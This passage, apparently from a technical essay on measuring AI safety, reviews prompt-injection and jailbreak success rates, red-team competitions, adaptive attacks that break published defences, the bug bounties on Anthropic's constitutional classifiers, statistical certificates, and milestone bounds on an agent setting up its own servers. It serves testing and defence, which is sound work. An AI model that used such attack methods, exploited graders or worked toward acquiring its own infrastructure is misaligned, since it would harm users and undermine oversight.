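Attack success rates also depend on the model's task. The blog SuperAlign reports figures from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6. Given 200 attempts, an automated attacker never succeeded against an agent that wrote code with a restricted set of tools. Against an agent that operated a computer through its screen, the attacker succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. Extra safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%. The two 200-attempt figures for the computer-operating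 agent match 11 and 8 successes out of 14. If the test had only 14 scenarios, the 95% intervals are 49% to 95% without the extra safeguards and 29% to 82% with them, so the safeguards may have helped much less or much more than the figures suggest.

VentureBeat reports that an adaptive attacker succeeded against the newer Opus 4.8 on 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment, or 2.09% with safeguards. Its predecessor withstood 200 attempts. The rates alone don't show whether the model became worse at coding safely, the attacker improved, or the environment was more permissive.

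The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. If the scenarios were a random sample of some larger set, the upper bound on the attack success rate across that set would be 2.3%, for attackers like those in the test. This is a good result, but it is far from showing that browser-based prompt injection is solved.

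### One competition, three success rates

What counts as one trial can matter as much as the number of attempts. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on a public competition held in March and April 2025. Nearly 2,000 people attacked 22 models in 44 simulated jobs, such as a shopping assistant or a medical records clerk, for prizes totalling $171,800. They made about 1.8 million attempts to get the agents to break their rules, and over 62,000 succeeded.

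About 3.4% of attempts succeeded. The average success rate per user session, which can contain several attempts, was 12.7%. The rate per target behaviour was 100%, because participants made every model commit every type of violation at least once. A company that deploys one agent in one job probably cares most about this last rate, since a single successful attack can be enough to leak a customer's records.

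The researchers then kept 4,700 of the best attacks and replayed them against 19 models, including some that hadn't been in the competition. With one attack per behaviour, the models broke their rules on roughly 20% to 60% of behaviours. With ten, the rate was close to 100% for most models. These rates assume an attacker who starts with a collection of proven attacks, so they would overestimate a beginner's success. But such collections circulate, and many of the attacks in this one worked on models they weren't written for. Attacks that beat the more robust models tended to work on the weaker ones too.

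The participants were also learning during the month. OpenAI's o3 joined late, so it faced attackers who had already practiced for weeks on other models. Zou and colleagues warn that this may have inflated its measured rate.

### Retesting defences that had reported near-zero success

Testing a new defence on a fixed collection of attacks can understate how often it fails, because the defence may stop every attack in the collection and still fail against slightly different ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and *jailbreaks* (prompts that get a model past its safety training). They used *adaptive* attacks, which change in response to the defence. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but against most of the defences, more than 90% of the adaptive attacks succeeded.

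Part of the study used 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that read untrusted material. The researchers first tried its fixed attack, then had a program search for attacks using up to 800 queries per scenario. The table gives some of the results. Spotlighting marks the text that the model should trust, PIGuard is a detector that screens incoming text, and MELON runs the agent twice and compares its actions.

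| Defence | Model | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | Median queries to succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| None | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| Spotlighting | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
| PIGuard | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| MELON | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| MELON | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 71% | 110 |

The second row shows most clearly that a correctly calculated bound for a fixed attack may not hold under adversarial search. GPT-5 Mini without any added defence had no failures in 80 scenarios under the fixed attack, which gives an upper bound of 3.7%. The search then succeeded in 75% of the same scenarios, twenty times the bound. The medians include only scenarios in which the search succeeded.

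As a group, people did even better than the search. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In the 29 scenarios that both the competition and the search covered, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours people, because hundreds of them could try each scenario and the search had a single run. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two were less successful than the search.

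Success per submission was much lower, rounding to 0.0% for some challenges. But the paper reports that participants beat every challenge, so a success rate that rounds to zero does not mean that nobody has broken the defence.

These results are strong evidence against relying on fixed attacks, but they don't rank the defences, because the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work on each one and used different benchmarks for different defences. GPT-5 Mini resisted the attacks more often than the other models. The researchers believe that attacks with a larger budget would defeat it too, which is plausible but still a prediction. They left out designs in which the agent fixes its plan before reading untrusted text, because the attacks would fail by construction in most of the scenarios. These designs come closer to proved robustness, though they suit fewer tasks.

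### A defence that survived long searches

Some defences withstand serious attempts to break them. The best-documented case is Anthropic's *constitutional classifiers*, models that monitor a chatbot's inputs and outputs and block dangerous content. Their training examples come from a written list of what to allow and what to forbid. They are mainly meant to stop *universal jailbreaks*, single strategies that get detailed answers to most dangerous questions in a field such as chemical weapons.

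Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested an early version of their system with a bug bounty that offered outsiders up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. They invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively took part. Participants knew how the system was built. To win the full prize, they had to get answers to ten questions at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours and submitted 113 reports. None met this standard, although some contained answers to several of the questions.

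If universal jailbreaks turned up at random at a constant rate, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about one per 1,600 hours. The number of testing hours is itself an estimate, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. This version also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so the result applies to a system that was too cautious to sell.

In February 2025, Anthropic opened a version focused on chemical weapons to the public for a week, with eight questions. Its *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web page with the same title as the paper, reports that 339 people took part, holding more than 300,000 chats over about 3,700 hours. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

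One success in 3,700 hours doesn't contradict a bound of one per 1,600, but the timing of the successes fits less well with the assumption of a constant rate. If each of the four successes had been equally likely to come on any of the seven days, the chance of all four coming in the last two would be under 1%. Participants had to work through the questions in order, they learned from their failures, and the company added a cash prize on the third day. If the test had ended after five days, there would have been no successes to report, and the hours spent would have looked like strong evidence of a low rate.

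The bounty also exposed a fault outside the classifiers. The software was releasing up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply, which at first made one report look like a universal jailbreak. Many of the highest-scoring reports succeeded mainly by exploiting the grader. Some attacks rewrote the question into a harmless one, and others produced very long answers that happened to match the marking scheme. Grading errors thus inflate measured attack success, as they do random-test results.

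*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successors and counts *high-risk vulnerabilities*, which are attacks that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions. The last column of the table adds exact 95% intervals, which assume that attempts are independent.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Rate per million | 95% interval |
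|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 19 | 10 to 32 |
| Single classifier that sees the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 9 | 1 to 32 |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 9 | 3 to 21 |
| Production version | 1 | 198,000 | 5 | 0.1 to 28 |

The production version has the lowest rate, and Cunningham and colleagues call its results the strongest of the four, but the counts are too small to establish that. Even if it were no better than the previous generation, there would be about a 15% chance of seeing one vulnerability or none in its share of the attempts. The real uncertainty is larger, because thousands of attempts may come from one person refining one idea. The systems also guarded different models, and the questions and payments changed between tests. The production version clearly reduced refusals of ordinary traffic, to 0.05%, and added far less computation.

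Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production version without finding a universal jailbreak, but the results for the two-stage version show that such a failure is only limited evidence that none exists. The bounty on the two-stage version was well paid and honestly reported, and in 569,000 attempts its participants found no attack that answered all eight questions in enough detail. But according to a footnote in the paper, expert testers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for that version, with substantial effort and automated tools.

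### What a red-team report needs to state

An attack success rate is therefore hard to use on its own. Readers also need the number of attempts, the unit in which the testers counted success, the hours spent, what the attackers knew, and whether they could change their approach after seeing how the system responded. The last two are easy to leave out, but they can change the result considerably.

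The search defeated MELON, which depends partly on a hidden prompt, more often when the attacking program was given information about the defence. With MELON running on Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios with no information and in 95% with a full description. Nasr and colleagues recommend telling testers how the defence works, as security researchers usually do. This seems right for a product with many users, because such details tend to leak. Attackers may also have different levels of access to the model. Some may see only its output, while others may also see the probabilities of each token or the model's weights.

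In the public test of the classifiers, a grader told participants immediately whether an answer was detailed enough. Anthropic points out that a real criminal would have to find out by trying the instructions, and that in real use the company could also watch for suspicious accounts and update the classifiers. Both differences made the test harder for the system than real use would be. A bounty with a modest prize can be easier for the system than real use, because a determined attacker may have stronger reasons to continue than the participants do.

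A useful report on the dictation system might read: "Six testers spent 40 hours each trying to make the system answer a spoken question. They knew how the fix worked and could read every transcript, but they had no access to the weights. They made 9,000 attempts, changing their clips as they went. Two clips succeeded. When each was played 100 more times, the system answered one 61 times and the other 4 times. Nobody tried computer-optimised sounds." These details show a reader which attackers the result covers.

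The report could also give success rates within 1, 10 and 100 attempts, because product teams can often limit attempts. If an account is locked after ten blocked requests, the 100-attempt figure matters less, unless the attacker can open more accounts. Attempts within a conversation count as well. Another VentureBeat article cites a test by the company Promptfoo in which jailbreaks of GPT-5.2 succeeded 4.3% of the time at baseline and 78.5% in multi-turn conversations.

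### When a search may stop

Since no search can prove that nothing is left to find, testers need some other reason to stop. One option is to estimate how likely the next test is to reveal a *new kind* of failure. The usual estimator, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, needs only two numbers:

chance that the next test reveals a new kind ≈ f₁ / n

Here n is the number of tests and f₁ is the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once. If a given test had come last, it would have revealed a new kind of failure only if no other test showed that kind. This is true of exactly f₁ of the n tests, so f₁/n is a fair estimate of the chance that one more test would reveal a new kind of failure.

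Say the dictation team draws 5,000 clips at random from a large collection of difficult scripts and gets 60 failures:

| Kind of failure | Times seen |
|---|---|
| Answers the question | 24 |
| Follows a spoken command | 13 |
| Completes a quotation | 9 |
| Translates the speech | 6 |
| Corrects the grammar | 4 |
| Four other kinds | 1 each |

The estimated chance that the next clip reveals a new kind of failure is 4/5,000, or 0.08%. The team can expect to play roughly 1,250 more clips before finding one, and can decide whether that is worth doing. Four is a small count, so the true chance could easily be twice as high. If every kind had turned up at least twice, the estimate would be zero, but like zero failures in a random test, that would not be an upper bound on the true chance.

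The estimate also depends on how the team sorts the failures. It would be 1.2% if the team treated each of the 60 as its own kind, and zero if it grouped them all as "wrong text". The team should settle the categories before counting, and should put failures in separate categories if the developers would have to fix them separately.

Software engineers use the same idea in *fuzzing*, where a program feeds another program huge numbers of generated inputs to make it crash. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats kinds of program behaviour like species still being discovered, and studies the Good-Turing estimate as a measure of *residual risk*, the risk of leaving detectable vulnerabilities undetected. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes how a security certificate could use such an estimate to give the probability that an attacker finds a vulnerability the assessor missed, if the attacker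 has similar or fewer resources and a similar or less efficient fuzzer. An attacker with better tools falls outside the estimate, as the expert testers of the two-stage classifier did.

The formula assumes that all tests come from one fixed distribution, but many fuzzers are designed to choose new tests based on earlier results. When an input reaches a new part of the program, the fuzzer keeps it and generates variations of it. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021) that this adaptive search biases the estimate.

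Suppose that in the dictation count, only the first 1,000 clips came from the broad collection and produced all four of the one-off kinds of failure, while the other 4,000 were variations on the most common failure. The formula still gives 0.08%, but the right estimate for another clip from the broad collection is 4/1,000, or 0.4%, which is five times as high. The 4,000 variations made the search look nearly complete without testing anything new.

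One discovery can also make others easier. A tester who finds that a second voice sometimes takes over the transcript may then find several related failures that random scripts would rarely reach. The chance of finding something new then rises during the search, whereas the formula relies on constant conditions. Human red teams work this way almost by definition, which may be part of why the public test of the classifiers was quiet for five days.

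Fuzzing researchers are still working out how far to trust such estimates. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposes a way to check related estimators, which predict how much of a program a fuzzer could ever reach. For language models, a sensible precaution is to keep part of the search fixed. The dictation team could draw 5,000 clips from the broad collection, without letting what it finds change which clips it draws, and calculate the estimate from those alone. Its testers can use other clips to investigate any failures they suspect. Each new kind of failure they find there that the fixed sample missed shows how little the 0.08% covers.

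## Certificates: bounds that hold for a whole set of inputs or attempts

If a search finds no failures, a better attacker might still have found one. A *certificate* is a proved bound on failure for every input in a stated set, including inputs that nobody tried, so no attacker limited to that set can exceed it. Its value depends on what the set contains. Suppose the developers could prove that the dictation system transcribes one clip of the pharmacy question correctly at any volume. The proof would cover attackers who can only change the volume, but not attackers who add a second voice.

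### Voting over noisy copies

One of the main methods comes from image recognition, where an attacker can often change a classifier's answer by altering an image too slightly for a person to notice. In *randomised smoothing*, the classifier votes on many noisy copies of the image instead of judging the image once. Other researchers had already proposed the idea when Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved exactly how much protection the vote gives. Their procedure has four steps:

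1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the image, and take the most common label as the candidate answer.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies, and count how many get that label.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound p on the label's true share of the vote, using the same binomial reasoning as Clopper-Pearson.
4. If p is above one half, convert it into a radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. No change to the image smaller than R can alter the result of the vote. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values.

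The proof relies on overlap. If an attacker changes the image by a distance d, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves by d, but many of the new copies could equally well have come from the old cloud, so the label can lose only a limited share of the vote. In the worst case, its share falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which stays above one half as long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). For example, a label with 99% of the vote keeps at least 90% after a change of size σ, and it can't lose its majority until the change reaches 2.3σ. The argument assumes nothing about the classifier, so it works for a neural network of any size.

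The number of votes limits the radius, however. If all n copies get the same label, the lower bound at 99.9% confidence is 0.001^(1/n), so even a classifier that is never wrong gets only these radii:

| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Certified radius |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.5σ |
| 1,000 | 2.5σ |
| 10,000 | 3.2σ |
| 100,000 | 3.8σ |
| 1 million | 4.3σ |

At the bottom of the table, using ten times as many copies adds only about half a σ to the radius. More noise also increases the radius, but it makes the images harder to recognise. On 500 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues could certify a correct answer within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of the images, with 67% accuracy on unaltered ones. For a radius of 3, they needed four times as much noise, and could certify only 12% of the images, with 44% accuracy on unaltered ones. Each image took 110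 seconds to certify on a graphics card of the time.

A radius of 1 covers changing one pixel value from black to white, or a thousand pixel values by 8 levels out of 255. Brightening a whole colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels by 8 levels, a harmless change that anybody might make, moves it a distance of about 12, which is far outside the certified set.

A sound recording is also a list of numbers, so the dictation team could in principle use the same method on a classifier that decides whether a clip contains a question. The certificate would cover small changes throughout an existing clip, but not a new sound added in front of it, as in the attack that stopped Qwen2-Audio from translating.

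### Certificates for text

Text is harder because you can't add a small amount of bell-curve noise to a word. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) instead removes random parts of the input. *AdaptDel* (2025) deletes random tokens to certify text classifiers against a limited number of insertions, deletions and substitutions.

An earlier method for language models needs no noise. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) considered attackers who add up to d tokens to the end of a harmful request to get it past a safety filter. Their procedure, *erase-and-check*, runs the filter on the full prompt, then without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to d tokens. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any version. One of these versions is the original request, so if the filter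 flags that request on its own, adding up to d tokens to the end can't get it through.

The share of harmful requests with this protection equals the share that the filter recognises when nobody has tampered with them. That share was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with a small classifier. The classifier may recognise a smaller share of other harmful requests, because the researchers trained it on examples from AdvBench, the same collection that the test requests came from.

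The extra checks also give the filter more chances to reject a harmless prompt. With Llama 2 and endings of up to 20 tokens, 97% of safe prompts still passed. Guarding against other attacks takes many more checks, as the table shows for a prompt of 50 tokens, including the attacker's tokens, and d = 20.

| Where the attacker may add tokens | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | about 800 |
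| Scattered throughout | about 100 trillion |

None of these cases covers an attacker who rewords the request. This gap is serious because even the ordinary rewording described earlier made Phi-4 far more likely to give a harmful reply.

Some certificates also assume something about the attacks. SmoothLLM is a defence that changes random characters in several copies of a prompt and combines the model's responses. Its certificate assumes that an attack always fails once k or more of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that this rarely holds, because success rates decline gradually as more characters change. It instead allows a small chance that the attack still succeeds, estimated from two known kinds of attack. This is more realistic, but the guarantee then depends on future attacks being about as fragile as those two, which is the kind of assumption a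 certificate is supposed to avoid.

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates how much sampling stronger evidence can require. It uses a million noisy samples for each harmful prompt to certify a detector of harmful prompts, rather than the model that writes the replies, and still describes the resulting bound as weak. Even a slight drop in the estimated detection probability can shrink the certified radius by several steps.

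### Conversations with several turns

A certificate for one message becomes much weaker over a conversation. If it guarantees at least a 95% chance that the model stays safe on each turn, whatever has happened before, then the guaranteed chance of staying safe for ten turns is 0.95^10, or about 60%. For 50 turns it is about 8%.

*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) slows this decline by sorting the states of a conversation into clusters. If the model is safer while the conversation stays within a cluster than when it moves to another, the bound can use the higher safety probability for most turns. In the paper's example, a conversation of 20 turns changes cluster three times. Applying the worst turn's safety probability of 90% to every turn gives a guaranteed probability of 12% that the whole conversation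 is safe. Using 98% for the 17 turns within clusters and 70% for the three moves raises the guarantee to 24%.

The bounds cover six models, all now old. The table converts the results into failure rates. A failure is any unsafe turn in the conversation. The measured rates come from attacks that begin with harmless requests and gradually escalate.

| Model | Bound, 5 turns | Measured, 5 turns | Bound, 10 turns | Measured, 10 turns |
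|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45% | 22% | 68% | 38% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49% | 26% | 72% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56% | 35% | 78% | 51% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60% | 38% | 82% | 55% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 64% | 45% | 87% | 62% |
| Vicuna-7B | 72% | 54% | 92% | 70% |

Liu and colleagues take the lower measured rates as confirmation that the bounds hold. This is weak support, because a bound on the worst attack could be wrong even if the success rates of the attacks they tried stayed below it. The formal guarantee also covers only changes of up to five characters to a reference message, which excludes the escalating attacks.

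The numbers in the table are probably best read as estimates of a certificate, because the theorem requires the lowest safety probability over all states in a cluster, while the experiments estimated safety from 100 samples per cluster. Even if all 100 samples were safe, the 95% lower confidence bound on average safety would be 97% per turn, which gives only 74% over ten turns. Guaranteeing 99% over ten turns would take about 3,000 safe samples per cluster, and that would still bound only the average safety across states, not the safety of the worst state. The certification took about 2.5 hours on one graphics card for an open model, so a larger sample seems feasible, but finding the worst state is harder.

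### Choosing when to abstain

A system can also lower its error rate by declining to answer when it is unsure. For example, the dictation system could mark doubtful transcripts for the user to check. Developers then need to know how cautious the system must be to keep the failure rate among accepted transcripts below a target.

Methods called *distribution-free risk control* answer this with a calibration set, which is a random sample of inputs with graded outputs. *Learn then Test* (2021) introduced a general version that tests each possible setting of a system against the target and allows for the number of tests. The form described by Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, goes through thresholds for a confidence score in a fixed order:

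1. Before looking at the results, choose a target, a confidence level and a list of thresholds.
2. Start with the strictest threshold, which accepts the fewest outputs.
3. Compute an upper confidence bound on the failure rate among the outputs it accepts.
4. If the bound meets the target, move to the next threshold. Otherwise stop, and use the last one that passed.

Suppose the dictation team grades 10,000 random clips and finds 60 failures, a rate of 0.6%. The team wants to be 95% confident that at most 0.2% of accepted transcripts fail. The confidence score used to decide which transcripts to accept might measure how closely each one agrees with a transcript from a simpler recogniser.

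| Lowest accepted score | Clips accepted | Failures | Observed rate | Upper 95% bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 4,000 | 0 | 0% | 0.07% | Pass |
| 0.95 | 6,000 | 2 | 0.03% | 0.10% | Pass |
| 0.90 | 8,000 | 6 | 0.08% | 0.15% | Pass |
| 0.80 | 9,000 | 14 | 0.16% | 0.24% | Stop |

The team sets the threshold at 0.90, so the system accepts 80% of its transcripts and marks the rest. A team that looked only at the observed rate would have chosen 0.80.

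The team could use the full 5% for each of its four tests because it tested the thresholds in a fixed order. The procedure can select a threshold whose true rate is above the target only if it first passes the strictest such threshold, and the chance of that is at most 5%. If the team had tried the thresholds in any order and kept the most convenient, it would have needed to divide the 5% among the tests.

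When failures are rare, the number of clips needed depends heavily on the type of bound. The example uses Clopper-Pearson, with which about 1,500 accepted clips and no failures show a rate below 0.2%. Kotte's standard bound adds √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) to the observed rate, where n is the number of accepted outputs and δ is the permitted chance of error. With δ at 5%, it would need about 460,000 clips to show the same. This makes it a poor choice for counting rare failures, though it is reasonable for the targets of 5% to 20% that Kotte mainly studied, and it also works for partial scores between 0 and 1.

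Every method must also abstain some minimum amount. If the system fails at a rate μ and the target is α, it must abstain on at least a share (μ − α)/(1 − α) of outputs, even if it abstains only on wrong ones. In Kotte's example, a large model has a 24% error rate when picking out names in news text, and must abstain at least 15.6% of the time to reach 10%. For the dictation system the minimum is only 0.4%, but the team's threshold rejects 20% because many correct transcripts have lower scores than some wrong ones. Improving the score would therefore reduce abstention far more than tightening the bound.

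In Kotte's experiments on six open models, even the best bound certified only 80 of 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and target. On most tasks, the models' error rates were well above the target to begin with.

### When future inputs differ

"Distribution-free" means that the inputs can follow any distribution, but future inputs must still come from the same distribution as the calibration set. Kotte broke this condition by calibrating a threshold on one dataset and using it on another where the model's error rate was above the target. The error rate among accepted outputs exceeded the target in 14 of 16 such transfers. A monitor that received the correct answer after each output rightly certified none of the 16, but deployed systems seldom get such complete feedback.

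An attacker can also break the assumption deliberately. For example, somebody who wants false text in a meeting transcript would look for clips that the dictation system gets wrong but scores above 0.90. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) uses a related procedure to choose instructions for a model that screens out attacks, and bounds the share of attacks the model misses. According to the paper, a change in the mix of attacks or users can invalidate the guarantee, which also doesn't cover attackers who adapt.

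Like the bound from a random test, the guarantee is also only an average, in this case over accepted inputs.

### From failed steps to a bound on a whole task

Some certificates cover a number of attempts. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for predicting how many replies a model can give to a particular prompt before the first unsafe one. The guarantee holds on average over prompts like those in the calibration set, so a 90% guarantee would allow the unsafe reply to come sooner than predicted for 1 prompt in 10.

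A task with several steps needs a different calculation. Developers who worry that an AI agent could do something dangerous, such as setting up its own servers, often divide the task into milestones. They prepare the situation at the start of each milestone and let the agent attempt that milestone several times. Success is the unwanted outcome here. If the agent fails every time, the developers would like to conclude that it is unlikely to complete the whole task, even over many attempts.

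Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, show that the conclusion depends heavily on what a failed attempt erases. They reanalysed a published test in which two early Gemini models each failed all ten attempts at each of a task's four milestones. Counting each try at one milestone as an attempt, they asked how many attempts an agent could make while leaving 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing the task was no more than 1%.

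The 40 failures limit how likely success can be at the four milestones. The least favourable case for the full-reset calculation is that all four have the same success probability p, with

(1 − p)^40 = 0.025, which gives p = 8.8%

The chance of passing four milestones in a row is then p⁴, or about 0.006%.

If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs four successes in a row. Among B attempts, such a run can start in B − 3 places, so the chance of completing the task is at most (B − 3)p⁴. This stays below 1% up to B = 169. (A computer-assisted calculation of the exact risk extends the limit to 185.)

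If the agent keeps its progress, any four successes are enough, however many failures come between them. There are 210 ways to choose four attempts from ten, and only 7 of them are consecutive. At p = 8.8%, the chance of at least four successes is 0.8% in ten attempts and 1.2% in eleven, so the same test record supports only ten attempts.

| What a failure erases | Attempts covered by the 1% bound |
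|---|---|
| All progress | 169 |
| Progress since a checkpoint after the second milestone | at least 20 |
| Nothing | 10 |

The middle row applies the researchers' counting method to one more case. The other two rows differ so much because the risk grows at different rates as attempts increase. When the risk is small, making ten times as many attempts multiplies it by about ten if failures erase all progress, but by up to 10,000 if they erase none. An agent that kept its progress and succeeded 8.8% of the time at each milestone would have a more than 99.9% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts. Ruling out completion to the same 1% standard would take about 190 failed attempts at each milestone instead of ten. Many real agents can save files and resume work, so full reset seems the wrong default assumption unless the environment enforces it.

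All these figures also depend on assumptions that the test doesn't check. In real use, the success probability at each milestone must be no higher than the probability from the prepared starting point, whatever has happened before. The agent must also be unable to skip a milestone or reach the goal by another route.

An average success rate is not enough. Suppose that in 8.8% of campaigns the agent has a plan that works at every milestone, and in the rest it always fails. Tests in separate campaigns would still show an 8.8% success rate at each milestone, and a record of 40 failures would be just as likely as before. But the agent would complete the task in its first four attempts 8.8% of the time, instead of 0.006%, even if every failure erased all its progress.

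Prepared starting points can also be harder than the ones an agent reaches on its own, because the agent may have left itself notes or chosen an approach that suits it. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite earlier work in which estimates from milestones were sometimes lower than the success rate on complete tasks. Developers could check for this by letting the agent continue after it passes a milestone and comparing its success rate at the next milestone with its rate from the prepared state. When every attempt fails, there are no continuations to compare, so the assumption that prepared starting points are no harder has to rest on other evidence.

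## Records of deployed systems

Once the dictation system is in use, it receives about 400,000 spoken questions an hour. These questions come from the deployment distribution itself, so the developers don't have to guess what it is. But nobody grades most of the transcripts, so many failures go uncounted. The users and the system may also change while the developers are still counting failures, and each failure affects someone who needed a correct transcript.

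### What a failure-free period implies

Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. Civil airliners had to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked whether a record of use could ever show that software was that reliable. Suppose that failures occur at a constant but unknown rate λ, and that the system has run for a time t₀ without one.

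1. The probability of such a record is e^(−λt₀).
2. If every value of λ seemed equally likely beforehand, Bayes' theorem gives λ the probability density t₀e^(−λt₀) afterwards.
3. The probability of surviving a further time t is e^(−λt), averaged over that density:

∫ e^(−λt) t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀/(t₀ + t), integrating over all λ from 0 upwards

The probability of no further failure is one half when the future period t equals the failure-free period t₀ already observed. After 10 million questions without a failure, the dictation system has an even chance of handling the next 10 million without one, and about a 9% chance of handling the next 100 million. For an even chance of a billion hours of failure-free flight, engineers would first need to observe a billion failure-free hours.

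Littlewood and Strigini concede that treating all failure rates as equally likely is unrealistic, since engineers usually know something about their software. They therefore calculate how much prior belief would make up for a short test. In their example, the goal is an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, and the test lasts 1,000 hours. With one suitable prior, the engineers must already put that chance at 45.8% before the test, and 1,000 hours without failure raise it only to 50%.

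Fixing each failure as it appears helps less and less over time, because the most frequent faults show up first. In test data from a command and control system, total running time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and only more failure-free running can show that it hasn't.

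### Starting from partial knowledge

Few developers could defend an exact prior probability for every possible failure rate. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that in *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor instead states only what the evidence supports, and the method then uses whichever prior fits that statement and gives the least favourable result.

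Say the dictation team wants to be 95% sure that the failure rate is at most p. From experience with earlier fixes, it has confidence θ that the rate is at most ε, a stricter limit. The least favourable prior puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above p, where a bad system is hardest to expose. After n questions without a failure, the confidence that the rate is at most p is therefore at least

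θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

With p = 0.01% and ε = 0.001%, the team needs these clean records:

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 0.001% | Clean questions needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 80% | 17,300 |
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 95% | 0 |

The ordinary zero-failure test needs about 30,000, although its 95% confidence level describes the test procedure, not a degree of belief. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also concludes that high prior confidence could reduce the testing of driverless cars to a feasible amount. The danger, shown in the last row of the table, is that a team that starts with enough confidence needs no evidence from use, so its argument depends entirely on where that confidence came from.

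But if ε equals p, the team learns nothing from even an endless clean record, because the least favourable prior then contains only rates on either side of p that no test can distinguish. The formula also assumes independent questions. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the method to runs in which one failure changes the chance of the next.

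### What the driving record now supports

The best-known estimate of how much use is needed to support a safety claim concerns driverless cars. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were at least as safe as human drivers. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports that they used a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, from which the rule of three gives a distance of 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

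Claims about injuries need far fewer miles. Human drivers had 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, according to RAND, so about 4 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that a system injures people no more often than human drivers do. Showing that a system reduces deaths takes many more miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites a RAND estimate of 5 billion miles for a 20% improvement, but criticizes the estimate for using a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes.

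Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports driving 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. It had 0.01 crashes involving serious injury or worse per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers in the same areas. The published differences imply that Waymo had 3 such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. If the human figure is exact, the 95% interval for the reduction is 85% to 99%. Crashes with any reported injury were 82% less frequent, a figure based on far more crashes.

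The record therefore supports the claim that these cars, on the streets where they drove, had far fewer injury crashes than the average human driver. It doesn't yet support a claim about deaths, for which Waymo says it has too few miles. Waymo also doesn't report fatal crashes separately. Even with no deaths, 271.3 million miles would give an upper bound of 1.10 per 100 million miles, just above Kalra and Paddock's benchmark. If all three serious crashes had been fatal, the upper bound on the rate of fatal crashes would be 2.9 per 100 million miles. The national death rate is also a poor comparison for taxis on city streets, and Waymo advises against using national averages.

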